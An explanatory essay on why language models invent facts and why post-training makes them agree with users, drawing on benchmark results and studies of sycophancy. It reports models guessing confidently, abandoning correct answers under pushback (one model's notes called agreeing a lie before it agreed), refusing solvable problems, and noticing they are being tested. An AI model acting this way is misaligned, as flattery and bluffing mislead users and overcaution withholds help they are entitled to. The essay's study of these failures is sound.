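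A model can learn spelling and grammar from text because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences. Birthdays have no such pattern, so knowing ten thousand of them doesn't help predict the next one. If a person's birthday appears in the training text once or never, the model has almost no information from which to predict it. But the model has learned that a date follows "was born on", so it spreads its probabilities over many dates and the program picks one. The resulting sentence sounds as certain as one that gives Einstein's birthday correctly.

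Fluency does not reveal errors, mainly because a model's wording comes from patterns that are very common in its training data, even when that data contains almost nothing about the fact being stated. A person who doesn't know a date will often hesitate or say "sometime in autumn", but a model can guess "30 September" as fluently as it writes anything else.

Kalai and his colleagues estimate how common these errors should be, using an idea from Alan Turing. If many of a collector's butterflies are the only ones of their species caught, there are probably many more species the collector hasn't caught. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

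Their more general result compares writing true statements with recognising them:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of statements that the model's own probabilities wrongly sort as true or false, in a test where half are true. V is the number of valid answers and E the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that training on text prediction tends to keep small. For a birthday the model has never seen, its probabilities do no better than a coin toss, so the misclassification rate is ½. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, V/E is about 0.003, so if δ is small, the error rate must be close to 100%.

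The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it shows that cleaning up the text would not be enough to prevent mistakes. Errors in real text lead to further mistakes, such as the theory that the sky reflects the sea, although post-training removes some common misconceptions.

Other errors disappear as models improve. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word as tokens, not letters. A related model that reasons before answering spelled the word out and correctly found one. Web search can also supply a rare fact if someone has published it. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

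By this argument, the beginner can rely on the model's explanation of scattering more than on details such as the date of a particular lecture on it. Thousands of texts explain why air scatters blue light, but perhaps only one gives that date. The model's answers will sound equally confident in both cases.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" (abstain) when it lacks a fact. Kalai and his colleagues think this has not worked better because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its score.

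If a wrong answer loses 3 points and p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is more than 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

For a penalty of L, answering pays when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50% and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for a 75% bar, but its own formula gives 3.)

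Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how this affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

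The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that guessing raises scores on these tests. It is harder to say how much of the problem the tests cause. Kalai and his colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for test scores whenever they choose data or compare versions of a model. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. They also reprint an older result showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers), and matched less well afterwards. That fits their argument, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the people rating the answers preferred ones that sounded sure.

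In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also gave four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and told them the scoring rule in advance, using rules equivalent to various penalties. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

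A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of a model's answers were right, although answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. So these models were overconfident even when the scoring rule discouraged guessing.

### How often the latest models guess

The newest models differ enormously in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in areas such as law, health, business, science and software. From the results, the firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

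wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. The table shows the firm's figures from October and November 2026, with each model at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
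| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is its wrong answers as a share of the questions it got wrong or left blank, not as a share of all its answers. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong and leaves 2 blank has a hallucination rate of 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, but only about 8% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 20 correctly, gets 20 wrong and leaves 60 blank has a rate of only 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, but half of its answers are wrong.

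The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the two measures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong, and that Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus got more questions right, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon, leaving partial answers aside.

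Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on this test. If Astra answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, it answered about 20% incorrectly.

These questions are deliberately hard because the firm removed those that models had mostly mastered, so the error rates don't carry over to easy questions such as why the sky is blue. The scores also don't show whether a wrong answer was a guess or a sincere mistake, if a model can make one, and lucky guesses count as knowledge. Still, every model was given the same questions, so the difference between 4% and 59% must come largely from how the developers built and trained them. That is good evidence for OpenAI's point that models can abstain instead of inventing answers.

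In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The firm then changed the questions, so the later figure of 59% does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have got worse.

The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these 3,000 questions a 10% weight in the firm's main ranking, and a low hallucination rate another 5%. With those weights, a model that gets 60% right and has made no errors so far should guess only if its answer is more than about 56% likely to be right, whereas any guess would be worthwhile if only accuracy counted.

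Models do much better when they are given a text than when they rely on stored knowledge. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote a program that generated an imaginary world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, then gave five models passages from it. Across 5,760 questions about details that the passages did not contain, none of the models made up an answer. A beginner is therefore safer pasting in an encyclopedia article than asking without one, at least for questions about what the article contains.

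### From one message to fifty

Even when the error rate is low, the chance of at least one error grows as a conversation gets longer. If each message independently has a probability r of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in n messages is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The LearnLM trial in British schools gives a low value of r. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that a review found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages the model drafted, or about 0.14%. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in 50 messages is 7%. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, it would be 64%.

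The error rate in an open conversation is probably higher than 0.14%, because LearnLM was helping with school maths and had an explanation of each pupil's mistake. The reviewing tutors also looked only at drafts they had changed during the trial, so the count excludes any errors they approved without noticing.

But errors cluster by subject, so they are not independent. Suppose nine conversations in ten are about well-covered topics, where 0.5% of messages contain an error, and one in ten is about something obscure, where 15.5% do. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a 50-message conversation contains an error is about 30%, rather than the 64% it would be if errors were independent. The obscure conversations average nearly eight errors each. A user who has had a dozen flawless chats about popular science may therefore have learned little about how far to trust the model on her village's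 history.

Errors also lead to more errors because they stay in the transcript. TheoPhysEval includes a set of linked problems in which GLM 5.3 got a sign wrong early and carried the mistake through the rest. Largely because of this, the model solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without it (26). In a conversation, the user may also build on the error. If the beginner accepts that nitrogen is a blue gas, she may ask why the air in her kitchen looks clear, and the model may invent a reason.

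Handa and Azad found that spreading information over several messages can also cause new errors on factual questions, but each of their test conversations led up to a single question with a known answer. There is no comparable error rate to put into the formula for someone who moves from topic to topic over an evening.

### Whether the reader notices

A reader can catch an error only if it conflicts with something she knows or can work out. The beginner might reject the claim that nitrogen is blue because she can see that air has no colour. But if the model told her that scattering depends on the third power of the wavelength rather than the fourth, nothing in her experience would contradict it.

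Someone who judges a model's answer by how it reads can be misled. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People tended to overestimate, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This is a problem for learners, because a beginner often needs a longer explanation and is then more likely to believe it, whether or not it is true.

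People may not look for mistakes even when they are able to find them. The students in Turkey who practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chat apparently copied even arithmetic slips that they could have caught. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on the same problems, but that may also make people less watchful, since someone who has checked forty answers and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one.

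Expertise helps people check a model's answers, but some of the disagreements between models and the physicists who set the TheoPhysEval problems turned out to be the physicists' own mistakes. A beginner who thinks she has caught a strong model in an error about physics should take the possibility seriously, but it is no longer clear that she is probably right.

When Steyvers and colleagues also changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately whether its answers were correct. This remedy works only if that confidence is a good guide to correctness.

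### Training a model to admit doubt

Models contain some information about their own reliability. Kalai and his colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's activations, or its answers to questions about its own certainty, helped predict whether it was right. Calibration training is meant to make replies reflect that information, so that when a model sounds 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time.

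One way to train a model to state its confidence accurately is to score the confidence it states. If the stated confidence is q, the penalty can be (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. If it always claims certainty, its average penalty is 0.30, because it gets a penalty of 1 on the 30% of answers that are wrong. If it always says 50%, the average is 0.25. If it always says 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible. Training that reduces this penalty therefore pushes the model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right, whereas a score for accuracy alone is the same whatever confidence the model states.

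Calibration alone doesn't make a model's stated confidence useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and says "I'm 60% sure" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell the good answers from the bad ones. She needs the model to express more doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

A simpler method needs no training. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and his colleagues had a model answer each question twice and judge whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The method relies on the tendency of invented details to vary from one attempt to the next, as the three birthdays did. It reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, which lowered their accuracy scores. When the researchers announced a scoring rule that rewarded abstention, the method improved the scores of all four. However, it takes about three times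 as many calls to the model and cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

The most basic drawback of caution is that a model that answers only when it is fairly sure will withhold some correct answers. By the estimates above, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 13 fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 per 100 questions, but also about 7 fewer right ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so not all of that gap comes from caution.

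A model can also be too cautious. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra rejected two of the physics problems as impossible, though both had solutions. In Eliav's experiment, models near the limit of the text they could handle invented nothing, but their refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. A learner who gets a refusal knows she doesn't have an answer, but if refusals are frequent, she will probably switch to a model that always answers.

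How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and his colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. Someone thinking aloud about the colour of the sky is closer to the first case. She may well want the model's best guess, provided it is labelled as a guess. But a test that marks answers only as right, wrong or blank gives no credit for the label.

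## Why a model agrees with its user

A model may correctly explain that scattering makes the sky blue when the beginner asks a neutral question, but agree with her if she first says that the sky reflects the sea. The error then comes from her message, not from a gap in what the model learned. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is post-training that learns from people's ratings. Their measure is the average probability, across messages that signal a false belief, that the model's reply endorses that belief. It excludes mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

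### Four ways to agree too much

That definition fits only some of what researchers call sycophancy. The table separates four forms and sets a polite or reasonable reply beside each.

| What the model does | Sycophantic reply | Polite or reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim | Confirms that the sea gives the sky its colour | Mentions that many people think so, then points out that the sky is blue over deserts too |
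| Gives up a right answer | Drops scattering because she repeats that she is sure | Adds sunlight and eyesight to the explanation because she asks about violet |
| Praises weak work | Calls her muddled essay on optics ready to publish | Praises the clear opening and shows where the second half contradicts it |
| Adopts her viewpoint | Describes a tax policy only as her party would | Makes the best case for her party's policy because she asked for it |

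Sycophancy differs from courtesy in that it changes a model's verdict and not only how the model delivers it. When a model changes its mind, the reason matters. The violet objection was a real argument, and a model that ignored it would be a poor partner. If the beginner had only repeated herself more firmly, she would have given the model no new information about the sky. Some cases fall in between. If she mentions that she is a meteorologist, that is some evidence that the model has missed something, so it should recheck its answer but not simply drop it.

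If a model would agree with both of two users who hold opposite beliefs, its agreement is not evidence for either belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias towards agreement can work this way, because it favours whatever the user thinks rather than one side of a debate.

A model that scores well on one form of sycophancy may still show others. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that agreement and praise can occur separately in a model. It also cites an experiment in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the users expressed emotion. A model can in principle be both courteous and accurate, but training it to be courteous can evidently make it less accurate.

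### From raters' preferences to a model's habit

Post-training usually involves a second program, called the reward model, that learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores each answer accordingly. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A model's tendency to agree with its user can come from the people who compare its answers. According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Jain and colleagues report that the same paper found that models often abandoned correct factual answers when the user asked something like "Are you sure?"

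The reward model typically assumes that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. In an invented example, a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct her. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward model has to score it higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before this training. The table shows how often it would agree afterwards.

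| Strength of training (β) | Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Raters prefer correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Raters' mild preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in the model to agree with its user. The same amplification favours honesty if raters slightly prefer it.

The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with users beforehand. If it agreed only once in a thousand times, the 60% preference with β at 5 would still leave it agreeing less than 1% of the time. Training has little agreement to amplify when the model already gives the right answer whatever the user believes. This is somewhat reassuring for someone asking about well-covered physics, at least in her first message.

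Shapira and colleagues also show that agreement doesn't necessarily score higher just because raters usually prefer it. The result depends on the average of the log-odds, which become large when a preference is strong. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of three dull corrections 60% of the time but beats a fourth, excellent one only 10% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each dull correction and −2.20 for the excellent one. If the four corrections are equally common, the average is about −0.25, so correction scores higher on average. A few excellent corrections in the training data could therefore do a lot to counter the preference for agreement.

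The researchers tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with the user. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or a challenge, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher for the rest.

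When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest, increasing the number of replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward model favoured it and rarer on the others. The model also became more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning. The experiment is fairly good evidence that training amplifies whatever bias a reward model has. The claim that this bias comes from the people who rated the answers is based on earlier work.

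A rater who doesn't enjoy flattery may still choose the more supportive answer out of kindness to the user, or may share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that seems right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second problem is worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because the rater then has all the same misconceptions as the user.

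A bias that raters share is also hard to spot, because developers often check ratings by seeing whether raters agree with one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this problem for a related bias, caused by raters' working conditions. If the same conditions bias all the raters in the same way, their ratings will match and the check will miss the bias. It would also miss a shared preference for agreeable answers.

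The best-known public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because its replies had become too flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that such lapses come from giving too much weight to short-term signals of what people prefer. When those signals are users' reactions to their own conversations, the person who asked the question also judges the answer, which is the problem described in the conjecture. A company can change several things in one update, so the episode illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

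### What two weeks of history do to advice

Post-training makes a model tend to agree with its user, and a conversation can strengthen that tendency. Jain and colleagues tested this by giving five models ten requests for advice about everyday conflicts, along with the two-week histories of their 38 students. The histories averaged 90 queries and ranged from 14 to 277.

The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the person telling the story behaved badly, and in all ten they had decided that the storyteller did. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the stories so that any student might have sent them and so that each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o judged the replies, counting one as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of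 the time.

Each model answered with no history, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile that a model had summarized from that history. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | With the student's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
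| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

By these estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the user not at fault in about three cases out of ten without a profile and about three out of four with one. GPT 5.1 did not get significantly worse, but even without any history it judged the user not at fault in about 41% of cases.

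Surprisingly, a short profile usually had a larger effect than the whole history it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Commercial products also build and use their profiles in ways the researchers could not test, so the 45 points do not measure the effect of Gemini's own memory feature.

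The Reddit verdict is also a debatable standard, because forum readers saw a detailed story, and a short retelling may have left out whatever made the person look bad. That could explain part of the high rates without history, but it can't easily explain why the rate jumps when the model gets the same retelling with a profile attached.

### Personalisation and agreement

A model needs clues about the user to adjust its level to her, and it can use the same clues to work out what she would like to hear. Jain and colleagues examined this second use on political topics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on matters such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's history and once without. The student then rated how close each explanation came to their own views, from 1 to 4, without knowing which one was written with the history.

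Conversation history alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved towards the student's views only when the model could also describe those views accurately. Students whose politics the model described very accurately gave ratings about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than students whose politics it could not guess. The shifts are modest, but the students had not asked for slanted explanations. They had used the chatbot for whatever they liked, and GPT 4.1 Mini still described the politics of 71% of them at least somewhat accurately.

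In the advice experiment, by contrast, how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it took the student's side. The two forms of sycophancy may therefore have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

A model can personalise its answers without agreeing with the user. If a profile records that the beginner left school physics at fourteen, the model should choose simpler words and leave out the formula. If it records that she is proud of her sea theory, the model might correct her more gently, but the physics should stay the same. Politics and personal advice are harder, because what the user values is sometimes part of the question. A vegetarian who asks for a dinner recipe wants the model to take her view for granted, and would rightly be annoyed if it argued for eating meat every time. But when she asks whether a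 diet is healthy, the model should give her the same evidence it would give anyone else.

### Giving up a right answer

Advice rarely has a single right answer, so a model's giving way is easier to see on questions of fact. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, asked five models about images, including clock faces, medical slides and mathematical figures. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly, then tested whether it would still give the right answer when a user asserted a wrong one. The user did this either in the same message as the question or in a second message, after the model had answered.

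| Model | Wrong answer comes with the question | Wrong answer comes after the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |

The figures show how often each model adopted the user's answer. Some of the changes may be luck, since a model that guessed right the first time can guess differently the second. But luck affects both columns, and the models moved in different directions. When they had already committed to an answer, Grok adopted the user's much less often and Claude adopted it more often.

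When the user's question included a wrong answer, the models adopted it 58% of the time on average if the user stated it plainly, and 24% of the time if the user stressed their conviction. The models may treat a plain statement as information about the image, and a show of confidence more as an attempt to persuade. Rewording the messages changed the order among the weaker kinds of pressure, so the exact ranking is not reliable.

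Tang and colleagues built SPINE to test what happens when a user keeps challenging a model rather than challenging it once. Another language model plays a user who is certain of a false belief. This simulated user may not concede and must make a new argument in every message, choosing from a list of 23 fallacies and plain disagreement. The conversation lasts up to 25 turns but ends early if the tested model collapses, which means that it states the false belief as a general truth in its own words. Softening its position does not count as collapse.

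The researchers ran 100 questions with a false premise and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype is true. The table shows the percentage that had ended in collapse by the fifth and twenty-fifth turns.

| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
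| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It still held firm at the ninth turn but agreed with the user at the twelfth. Its working notes for that reply described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not include one.

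Four of the models Tang and colleagues tested, including a small open one called Olmo 3 7B Think, produced readable working notes. Depending on the model and type of question, the correct position still appeared in the notes in 50% to 89% of the cases they could examine where the model gave in to the user. In these cases the model had not lost the information. Tang and colleagues conclude that it chooses to please the user. That goes further than the evidence, because other research has found that such notes do not always reflect the computation that produces the answer.

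Islam and colleagues found instead that the user's claim often distorted the reasoning itself. When they restored a model's original reasoning about mathematical figures and let it answer again, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct. The tasks may explain the difference. The fact about traffic lights fits in one sentence and can remain intact in the notes, while a maths problem takes several steps, and aiming for a wrong answer can distort any of them. A user who reads the notes would more easily catch an answer that contradicts them than one that follows from distorted reasoning.

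SPINE is deliberately harsh, so its figures show what persistent pressure can do but don't measure how often this happens in practice. Real chats are usually far shorter, and few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns without conceding anything or losing interest.

Claude Sonnet 5 also played the simulated user and judged every conversation, including its own, so its score is less trustworthy than the others. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88. The collapse rates also include questions that a model failed to answer correctly in its first reply, which reflects ignorance rather than sycophancy. The four commercial models had only two to eight such questions out of 100. With those questions excluded, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate still rises from about 23% to 64%, almost the same as with them included. The problem matters far more for the small Olmo models, which failed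 to answer at least 37 of the 100 questions correctly in their first reply.

In another respect, the count is too lenient. One reply about a supposedly dishonest nationality advised the traveller to act as if everyone in the country were out to get them. The judge did not count this as a collapse because the reply never stated the stereotype as fact.

### Long histories and loaded ones

Collapse rates rise with the number of turns, but each extra turn in SPINE also adds another argument, so the experiment alone can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content.

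Other results suggest that content matters more than length. When Eliav put false premises into questions about the imaginary world, the models accepted them in at most 8.3% of cases, even with up to 512,000 tokens of text to read. The text was reference material rather than conversation, so nobody in it was putting pressure on the model. Eliav also summarises an experiment by Prasad (2026), with 80,433 trials on six models, in which whether earlier messages leaned towards agreement or correction mattered much more than the amount of text. Length had a reliable effect only in the smaller models.

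A comparison within SPINE supports this. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false premises after five turns of fixed, pre-written objections, and on 50% after five turns of objections that responded to its replies. The number of turns was the same, so the difference came from what the user wrote.

The kind of argument also seemed to matter. The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of faulty logical arguments and 22% of plain disagreements. The 44% figure may overstate the effect of emotional appeals, because the simulated user chose when to use each tactic and may have used them when a model's position was already weakening.

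Length seems to have some effect of its own. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' histories with unrelated chats of the same length, sycophantic advice still rose by 5 percentage points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama result is doubtful, because long histories sometimes made the model produce gibberish and the researchers had to discard more than half of its unrelated chats. But the other two results suggest that a long history can weaken a model's judgement even when it contains no opinion to agree with.

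For someone who thinks aloud with a model, a long conversation of varied questions is probably less of a problem than a shorter one spent defending a single idea. Defending an idea fills the transcript with the user's own arguments, and each concession the model makes remains there and influences its next reply.

### Training a model to disagree

The most direct repair is to change the score. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

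corrected score = r − λ

They calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the replies that agree with the user, and m₀ is the same average over those that correct the user. In the invented example, where raters preferred agreement 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.41. This exactly cancels the advantage, so the model still agrees 20% of the time, however strong the training is.

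The penalty therefore stops sycophancy from growing but does not remove what was already there. A larger penalty could remove it, but might also change more of the model's other behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derived their penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy, but that experiment used the corrected score to pick the best of several replies.

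Penalising a model for agreeing with a mistaken user requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when a reply only goes along with the user's framing. The model may also learn wordings that the program misses. A more serious problem is that developers must know when the user is wrong. They can check this for trivia questions, but penalising all agreement would teach the model to disagree with users who are right.

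Another approach is to rely less on human preferences. Training on problems that a program can check, such as proofs or code, avoids the bias if the check is sound, because the program doesn't reward agreement. Developers can also have a model judge answers against written rules, and Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for this. But the judging model may have learned the same bias in its own training. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about raters is correct, it would also help if the person who asked a question didn't rate the answers to it.

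The models in SPINE resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues think targeted training may explain this, because developers explicitly train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to hold on to an ordinary fact under pressure. That is plausible, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. More reasoning does not seem to be enough to stop models from giving in. The version of Olmo that reasons before answering collapsed on 88% of the false premises, compared with 90% for the ordinary version, and on 62% of the stereotypes, compared with 44%.

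Training against agreement can also go too far. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its pre-release tests, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But the new model also gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. For someone with a half-formed idea, such a reply may be as useless as flattery.

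### Results for newer models

Sonnet 5 is also the model that gave in on 74% of SPINE's false premises. The two results are compatible, because a model can be much less sycophantic than its predecessor and still yield to someone who keeps arguing. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report, relays a finding by Anthropic's testers that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, was similarly prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". In Anthropic's automated tests for sycophancy, Opus 4.7 nonetheless scored close to earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

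Later models have not improved steadily on every kind of honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to say something false when the falsehood seemed to do little harm. These instructions came from the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation, so the result does not show that the model gives in more easily to users. It still matters to people who use a model through another company's app, because they usually cannot see those instructions.

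Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The audit combines many kinds of behaviour, from dishonesty to irreversible actions, so readers can't tell from the overall score how much of the improvement concerns agreement with users. SPINE tested neither Opus 5.5 nor Mythos 5.1.

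Models may also recognise when their developer is testing them, and better scenarios may not fix this. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 remarked much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, and the company could largely distinguish tests from real use by the model's internal activity. It saw only modest effects on behaviour. But if a model contradicts simulated users more readily than real ones, its test score will overstate how readily it disagrees with a real person who is attached to a theory.

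## What an agreeable model does to a learner's beliefs

An agreeable model can mislead the beginner without telling her anything false. Suppose she asks it to help her test the idea that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. It could point out that the sky is a brilliant blue over many tropical seas, and that sky and sea turn grey together in bad weather. Both observations are true and fit her theory. They also fit the scattering explanation, since water reflects the sky, but she doesn't know that. The answer leaves out that the sky is also blue over deserts, which counts against her theory.

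Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this kind of selection would mislead even a perfect reasoner. If a chatbot picks examples to fit a person's guess, and she treats them as independent evidence, she will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

The argument is easiest to follow in a game the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, where players try to find the hidden rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. In a toy version, only two rules are possible. Rule A, "even numbers rising by two", fits 10 triples. Rule B, "all three numbers are even", fits 100 triples, including A's 10. B is the true rule, but the learner thinks both are equally likely.

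She guesses A and asks for another example. The chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, but she assumes that it picked a triple at random from those the true rule allows. The chance of getting 8-10-12 would then be 1 in 10 under A and only 1 in 100 under B, so by Bayes' rule her odds move to 10 to 1 in favour of A. After n such examples the odds are

(1/10)ⁿ ÷ (1/100)ⁿ = 10ⁿ

After two examples, she gives the wrong rule, A, odds of 100 to 1, so she is about 99% sure of it. A single triple picked at random from B would have had a 90% chance of ruling A out, because 90 of B's 100 triples break A.

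Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is about how the examples were chosen. If she knew the chatbot would pick a triple to fit A whichever rule was true, she would give 8-10-12 the same probability under both rules, and her odds would stay even.

Such a chatbot doesn't push people in any particular direction. If 200 learners start out undecided, 100 guess A and 100 guess B. Everyone who guesses A gets a triple that fits A. Of those who guess B, 90 get a triple that rules A out, and 10 happen to get one that fits both rules. The table shows what happens to these learners over two rounds, assuming that someone who is 91% sure of A guesses A 91% of the time.

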